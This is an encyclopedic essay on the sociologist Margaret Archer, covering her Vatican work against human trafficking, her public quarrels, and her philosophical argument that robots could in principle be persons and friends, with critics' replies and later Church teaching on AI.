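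The final text is closer than the draft to what Archer wanted. Target 8.7, on forced labour and child labour, also commits governments to "end modern slavery and human trafficking", words missing from the draft that Sachs had read out. Archer had hoped for a goal rather than a phrase within one target. It is uncertain how much she contributed to the change. She and Sachs pushed for such a change, and she told Rome Reports that the Academy would discuss its recommendations with Ban on 28 April. But Sachs had been fighting for changes for almost a year before the plenary, and many people worked on the text, which 193 governments had to accept.

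### The house in Kenilworth

By then Archer had begun to feel it was wrong to treat trafficking "just as an exercise in social policy". She told Pepinster she had never known any trafficked people. She had some money and liked DIY, so by August 2016 she had bought a small house in Kenilworth, near Warwick, and a charity had formed to run it. The Medaille Trust, a Catholic charity, referred two Nigerian women, who moved in rent free with their children. One had come to Britain at nine and worked unpaid as a domestic servant, and the other had spent 16 years in forced prostitution.

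British law gave victims 45 days of "recovery and reflection", which Archer found far too short. Her parish supplied clothes and furniture, helped with the bills and drove the families to the doctor. Some parishioners became trustees. The women could not work or attend training courses until they had residency, which was the problem the plenary had wanted to solve with permits.

Archer worried that the helpers might take over the women's lives. She said that people who have been in forced labour become passive and leave decisions to others. The women kept the heating on all the time, for example, and she wanted them to learn what it cost and decide for themselves. Her books treat this kind of deliberation as an ordinary human power, but these women had had little chance to use it. At a Vatican meeting in November 2017, she urged parishes around the world to open similar houses.

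### The quarrel over Sachs and Ban

Stefano Gennarini attacked the 2015 meetings from within the Church. He worked for C-Fam, the Center for Family and Human Rights, which lobbies against abortion at the United Nations. He objected that the Vatican had given a platform to Sachs and Ban Ki-moon, whom he considered perhaps the world's most powerful advocates of abortion and population control. In *The Wrong Way to Respond to Critics*, published in First Things, he criticized Sánchez Sorondo, who had told him that the draft UN goals did not even mention abortion. Gennarini replied that the goals referred to "reproductive health", and that the UN's definition of this term, dating from 1990s conferences, includes abortion. Vatican diplomats had opposed the term for years for that reason.

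Archer answered with a furious letter, which Gennarini published in full under the title *President of Pontifical Academy Responds to Critics of Vatican Conference*. She told him to blame her, since she had invited Sachs herself. She asked whether his concern for human dignity stopped at birth, and called such a view a "travesty of Catholic Social Teaching", which also condemns poverty and defends a living wage. Francis had received Ban in private audience on the day of the climate meeting, and she asked whether Gennarini had a higher moral standard than the pope.

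Archer was right that Catholic social teaching extends well beyond abortion, but Gennarini had not denied this. In his article, he called the work of Catholic charities against modern slavery essential, and said that his own small organisation dealt with abortion because so few others did so at the UN. Archer also did not answer his point about the term.

Sánchez Sorondo, in *A Response from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, was calmer and answered the article paragraph by paragraph. He wrote that both academies followed the Church completely on abortion, and that the UN leaves abortion law to each country. Gennarini had already pointed out that this does not settle what the term means. The chancellor's better argument was that Thomas Aquinas cited Aristotle as an authority although Aristotle accepted abortion, and that a Church that worked only with people who shared all its beliefs would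 have to leave the UN. He also reported that Sachs rejected Gennarini's description of his views.

The main disagreement was over whether an invitation on one subject gives a guest authority on others. Gennarini thought it did, because he believed the logic of sustainable development leads to population control. A post in the Catholic magazine Commonweal sided with the academies and complained that critics had dragged a debate about climate change and the poor back to abortion.

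### The quarrel over Bernie Sanders

A year later Archer fell out with the Academy's chancellor over a visit by Bernie Sanders, who was running against Hillary Clinton for the Democratic presidential nomination. On 8 April 2016 Sanders said that he would speak at an Academy conference a week later, just before the New York primary. Archer told Bloomberg News that nobody had contacted her, which she called a "monumental discourtesy". She said that Sanders had "made the first move" and might be after the Catholic vote. Talking Points Memo's *Sanders' Vatican City Visit Rankles Some Church Officials* reported that she also said the event was for 20 academics and would contain "nothing of policy relevance".

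The Sanders campaign called her account "categorically untrue". Sánchez Sorondo also disputed it. "This is not true and she knows it," he told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV. "I invited him with her consensus." He said the invitation had been his idea.

Fox News' *Sanders trip to Vatican conference causes dust-up* (2016) dates the written invitation to 30 March. Sánchez Sorondo had signed it "on behalf" of Archer and the organisers. It proves that Sanders was properly invited, which weakens her complaint against him. But it does not show whether his campaign had asked for an invitation first, and because Archer did not sign it, it is no evidence that she agreed. The Tablet's *View from Rome* (2016) concluded that she "was kept out of the loop". If so, Sánchez Sorondo, the chancellor, was mostly responsible for the discourtesy.

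Archer had wanted the Academy to campaign, and she had lobbied the UN the year before, so her remark about policy sounds odd. She presumably meant that the Academy should press for causes without helping a candidate.

### Her departure and her faith

Archer left the presidency in March 2019, after five years. Her successor was Stefano Zamagni, an economist from Bologna who had spoken at the 2015 plenary on how the global economy encourages trafficking.

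In the introduction to their 2020 interview, Archer and Morgan describe her as a Catholic who was unusual among social scientists in combining realism with religion. She had already brought the two together in *Transcendence: Critical Realism and God* (2004), written with the philosopher Andrew Collier and the sociologist Douglas Porpora. They argued that whether God exists is a question about reality, which believers and atheists can discuss rationally, and that academics should not treat atheism as the neutral starting point.

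In the campaign against trafficking, Archer based her moral argument on her faith. She wrote in the 2015 proceedings that every human being has dignity because all are children of God, and that trafficking denies this dignity by turning a person into an object. Her claims about repatriation and demand were ordinary social science, which could be tested against evidence whatever one believes about God. She stressed that the Church had addressed its social teaching to "all people of goodwill" since the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, and she welcomed allies of other faiths and of none, who could agree that nobody may own another person without sharing her religious reason.

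## Her argument that AI robots could be persons and friends

Archer believed that nobody may own another person, and in her last years she asked whether a robot could be a person. She told Morgan that critical realists had to keep up with social change, as medicine was altering the human body and engineers were giving robots abilities that had once seemed exclusively human. They also discussed a paradox that interested her. The public admired the programs that beat world champions at chess and Go, and accepted robots in surgery and in the care of old people, yet feared that AI would take over, a fear she called "robophobia". She used "robophilia" both for the marketing of robots as best friends and for the real friendship with robots that she thought possible.

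Between 2019 and 2021 she wrote about these questions in all four volumes of The Future of the Human, the second series from her research group. She edited the last volume, *What is Essential to Being Human?* (2021), with Andrea Maccarini. Her chapter on friendship with robots appeared in a Vatican book, *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2021), which she edited with Joachim von Braun, Gregory Reichberg and Sánchez Sorondo.

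Archer probably helped to bring AI to the attention of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, but others at the Vatican had taken it up first. The International Sociological Association's obituary credits her, as an adviser to the pope, with putting AI on the agenda, though the dates suggest a smaller role. The older Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which covers the natural sciences, held a symposium on AI on 30 November and 1 December 2016, according to its *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016). Catholic News Agency reported that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whose work Archer later used, spoke there on whether machines could be conscious. The two academies then organised a conference on robotics and AI, with the same title as the later book. Gomes (2019), in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*, dates it to 16–17 May 2019, about two months after Archer's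 presidency ended, so the planning must have started while she was in office.

### Four premises

In Archer's definition, a person needs a body, but a body alone is not enough. A person also needs a first-person perspective, the capacity to think of oneself as oneself, an idea she took from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. Archer added reflexivity and concerns to these requirements. She argued that without concerns the other capacities would not lead to action, since someone to whom nothing mattered would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. From these premises she concluded that personhood does not in principle require a human body.

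The fourth follows easily, because none of the first three mentions being human. Whether a machine could ever meet the definition is a separate question. Her opponents said that a machine has no "I", so it has no self to reflect on and nothing can matter to it. Archer sorted their objections into three "barriers": normativity, emotion and consciousness.

### Right and wrong

Archer responded to critics who say that a robot cannot tell right from wrong by asking whose right and wrong they meant, since morality changes and parents today give their children mixed messages. She also thought that people rely on morality less than they used to, now that officials govern much of life by regulation. People can sort their rubbish as the council demands while thinking the rules idiotic, and a driver weighs the fine for speeding against the time saved. Archer argued that if people can comply without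 guilt or shame, it matters less and less whether a robot can have such feelings.

That may be enough for sharing a road with a robot, but not for trust, which Archer considered the first step towards friendship. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine will speed where there is no camera, and people need trust most where nobody is checking. Archer thought that trust grows out of successful practice together, as between a trapeze flyer and a catcher. Practice does give the flyer good reason to rely on the catcher, but if the catcher holds on only because doing so benefits the catcher, the flyer has to hope that this will always be the case.

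### Emotion

In *Being Human* Archer had defined emotions as commentaries on people's concerns. People fear freezing water because of the kind of body they have. A robot would face other dangers, such as rust and long power cuts, and could detect them without feeling anything. Archer thought that people, too, often care without feeling, as when they keep spare light bulbs or check the warranty on a new appliance. Conversely, many people wept over a photograph of a dead baby on an Aegean beach and then did nothing for asylum seekers. She concluded that emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for caring. In a fire, a robot that coolly worked out the danger might do better than a panicking crowd.

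The photograph shows that feeling is not sufficient. The light bulbs are weaker evidence that feeling is unnecessary, because people who store them calmly would still dislike sitting in the dark. Morgan (2021) makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that Archer read and commented on before publication. He accepts that a task may involve no feeling and that panic doesn't help anyone out of a burning building, but he thinks a prime reason anything matters to people is that they are emotional beings.

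Douglas Porpora, who had written *Transcendence* with her, shared the doubt. In *On robophilia and robophobia*, Porpora (2021) questioned the minor role she gave to sentience, the capacity to feel, compared with sapience, the capacity to think. Archer answered him in the same volume with a chapter titled "Sapience and Sentience". In the Vatican book she gave emotion only a supporting role, saying it can strengthen people's commitment to what they care about but can also mislead them.

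Sociologists had already complained that she neglected emotion. Carrigan (2012), in *Emotions and Reflexivity*, defended her by pointing to her long account of it in *Being Human*. His defence works less well for the AI papers, because in them she argues that a being could do without emotion altogether.

Some critics' objections concern qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Archer replied that humans cannot compare their qualia with one another either. She could describe her toothache to a dentist but not show that it felt like the dentist's own. Still, the dentist has good reason to believe her, because they have the same kinds of teeth and nerves. That reason does not apply to a robot. This doesn't settle whether the robot feels anything, but it makes the question harder to answer than it is for another human being.

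### Consciousness

Archer called consciousness the ultimate barrier, and she tried to overcome it with her theory of the internal conversation. People who talk to themselves take turns at speaking and listening. They try out words, find them inadequate and look for better ones, as William James had described. A robot that uses language well can also speak and listen, so Archer saw no reason to deny it an internal conversation. She argued that choosing the better word takes judgement, that judgement is a kind of thought, and that thought brings consciousness with it. In support, she quoted the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's claim that "consciousness is self-consciousness".

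Frankfurt argued that an experience of which one was wholly unaware would be an unconscious experience, so anyone who is conscious of something must also be aware of being conscious of it. His argument assumes a conscious being, so it doesn't establish what Archer had to show, that something that speaks and listens is conscious. Many language models now write out their reasoning and correct it before they answer, which closely fits her description of an internal conversation but doesn't show that the models are aware of the words.

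The two accounts also differ on timing. In Archer's internal conversation, a gap, however small, separates a question from its answer, so the same being can speak and then listen. For Frankfurt, awareness is part of the experience itself. By his standard, a thought that the speaker noticed only on listening would have been unconscious until then.

### Homer and Ali

Archer faulted all three objections for dealing with what a robot could do by itself. She wanted to look at a robot and a human working together. In her earlier books, a child first gains a sense of self ("I"), then discovers its position in society ("Me"), joins with others to pursue shared aims ("We") and takes on a role of its own ("You"). She proposed that a robot could start with "We" and go on to "Me", "I" and "You".

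Her example was a medical researcher, Homer, who receives a robot called Ali as part of a grant to study a lethal tumour. At first Ali processes more data than Homer could ever read. Some cases support Homer's hypotheses and others cast doubt on them. The two discuss the results and decide that they also need qualitative data, which Ali has no software to analyse. Ali surveys programs that could do this, reads reviews of them in online journals and extends the project. For Archer, Ali has now taken responsibility as part of a "We".

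Homer then keeps asking for more. Ali works out which skills it can add, which it can adapt by rewriting its software and which are beyond it, and so discovers the powers and limits of its own body. It makes the changes and sometimes has to correct mistakes. Archer contrasted Ali, which is aware of the changes it has made in itself and has records of them, with a thermostat, which reacts only to a change in the room.

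Much of the story depends on the word "wanted". When the software turns out to be missing, Archer writes that Ali "wanted to help his boss", and adds that its employment depended on solving the problem. Wanting something means having a concern, and on her definition concerns are part of what makes a person. She was trying to show how a self could emerge from joint work, but Ali already has a want, and a job to lose, before the self has emerged. She could say that "wanted" only means that Ali had a goal, as a chess program has the goal of winning. But then the story no longer shows that anything matters to Ali, and Archer had said at the outset that she was not interested in behaviour that merely resembles a person's. The records don't show that anything matters to Ali either, since an ordinary computer keeps a log of its own updates.

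The reversed order raises a further difficulty, because on Archer's account a baby gets its sense of self from handling things, whereas Ali has language and a colleague from the start. Archer may be right that a robot would develop differently, but she still needed to explain what would give it a sense of self instead.

### What makes a friend

Archer defined friendship by the relational goods it produces, such as trust. Neither friend can take away a private share of these goods, just as no player can take home a share of a football team's teamwork. Acting together is not enough, since four prisoners who row a boat to freedom do not necessarily become friends. Both parties have to benefit and expect to go on benefiting, though they may value the work for different reasons. For example, Homer might have lost his mother to the tumour, while Ali has no concern for humanity.

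She granted that this falls short of Aristotle's perfect friendship, in which people value friends for their own goodness. One bad quarrel can also end a friendship limited to work or golf. So she imagined Homer and Ali doing other things together. They could not go out for a meal, but they could watch football, and Ali could complain about how science fiction films portray robots. They might also win a lot of money gambling online.

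Archer excluded dogs. An owner may believe that the dog shares a common purpose, but she thought this could be established only from the dog's behaviour. The same is true of Ali, and a dog at least gives every sign of feeling pleasure and fear. Ali can talk about its purposes, but its words are evidence of a shared purpose only if they express something that matters to it.

### Electronic persons

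In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution suggesting that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" with rights and obligations. Archer, unimpressed, compared the proposal to the legal personhood of companies, which protects owners and executives from having to pay when a court finds the company at fault. She thought electronic personhood would likewise protect the people who design and sell robots. She noted, with an exclamation mark, that one legal commentary took the sale of electronic persons for granted.

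According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, the proposal's supporters presented it as a way to assign liability and compensate people for harm. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter condemning it. Shielding manufacturers may therefore have been a likely effect of the proposal rather than its aim, but Archer was right that nobody had proposed the status for the robots' sake. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has since argued for "non-human corporations", an idea again modelled on companies.

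Archer listed the rights she found missing, which included the rights to stand for election, hold a passport, own property, compete for jobs, marry, adopt and be protected against discrimination. The last on her list, and perhaps the most contentious, was that churches should have no blanket ban on receiving AIs.

### Human beings and persons

Christian Smith, another critical realist, held that personhood is the hallmark of human beings and that dignity is inseparable from it. Archer called this "essentialist speciesism" and counted Smith among the robophobes. In *What is Essential to Being Human?* she and Maccarini asked defenders of human exceptionalism to name the property that sets humans apart and to explain why no AI could ever acquire it.

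The challenge is fair, but Smith's view that every human being is a person has the advantage of including newborn babies and people in a coma. Archer's definition seems to leave them out because it requires reflexivity and concerns. As Ábrahám (2025) shows in *Personhood in the digital realm*, Archer thought that people could be friends with a being whose body is not organic, but not with an anonymous human on a life-support machine. She still held that every human being has worth and dignity, as made in the image of God, so for her dignity did not depend on meeting the definition of a person. This protects the patient only if people accept her religious reason or find another.

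Ábrahám compares Archer with Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research for most of his career. Both were realists, and both believed that people learn to cope with the world through their bodies before they reason about it. Dreyfus concluded that computers could not think without bodies, and worried about how the internet affects people who spend their lives on it. Archer agreed that a body was necessary but thought it could be made of metal. Ábrahám finds it curious that she neglected Dreyfus's work.

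Dreyfus aimed many of his arguments at programs that followed explicit rules, and those arguments apply less well to systems that learn from examples. His point about the body still matters for Archer, because her account of how a self begins depends on it.

### The Church after Archer

A cardinal had once advised Archer to write about social problems and not "tangle with theology". Church authorities have since taken a position very different from hers. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments, treats intelligence as an essential part of how God made humans in his image. It also says, in a passage quoted by LaPresse (2025), that AI cannot replicate moral discernment or establish authentic relationships. In *AI*, published in the Vatican newspaper, Tornielli (2025) wrote that AI is a tool that does not think, and that attributing human characteristics to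 it is misleading.

Pope Leo XIV told theologians in September 2025 that human dignity is "irreducible to any digital android", LaPresse reported. In May 2026 he wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, that no machine can ever replace the splendour of humanity (Leo XIV, 2026).

Archer could have agreed with the pope about dignity, since she also traced it to God. She could also have accepted the note as a description of the AI of 2025, because her robot was imaginary. But if the note meant that no AI could ever form a real relationship, it contradicted what she had tried to prove, and it did so on the basis of what God made humans to be rather than capacities that a machine might one day acquire.

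### Chatbots

Archer wrote these papers before ChatGPT appeared, and in 2023 Carrigan called them incredibly prescient. She asked readers to imagine a robot that could use language, learn, correct its own errors and adapt itself to its task. The AI systems of 2026 converse fluently, find mistakes in their own work and write extra software when a job requires it, as Ali did. Their learning is more limited, because what a model learns in a conversation usually lasts only as long as the conversation or the notes it keeps. Archer also complained that engineers hardly ever studied how AIs might talk to one another. AI agents now work in teams and exchange messages.

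These systems fit her first premise less well. A chatbot has no body in any ordinary sense. It runs on many computers at once and talks to many people, whereas Ali learned what it was by finding out what its one body could do.

People have befriended chatbots all the same. The philosopher Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, cites a finding that a fifth of high school students had used AI romantically or knew someone who had. She argues that these relationships are not friendships. In her view, friends must care about each other for the other's sake, and this care must dispose them to look after each other. A language model can comfort someone, but Helton thinks it doesn't care about the person, because it lacks consciousness, passions and deep values.

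She also finds a problem on the human side. An owner can look after a car or a record collection, but only by serving somebody's needs or the thing's function, because a car has no interests of its own. Helton believes the same is true of a language model, so even a devoted user cannot care for it "for its own sake".

Helton assumes that current models are not conscious and says little about future ones, so she doesn't refute Archer's claim about what is possible in principle. Archer also asked less of friends. She didn't require them to care about each other for the other's sake, but she did require both to benefit from the friendship. Homer benefits if the research succeeds. For Ali to benefit, things must be able to go well or badly for Ali itself, not only for the people who use it. AI systems now have fluent language and skill at teamwork, but these abilities don't establish that things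 can go well or badly for them.
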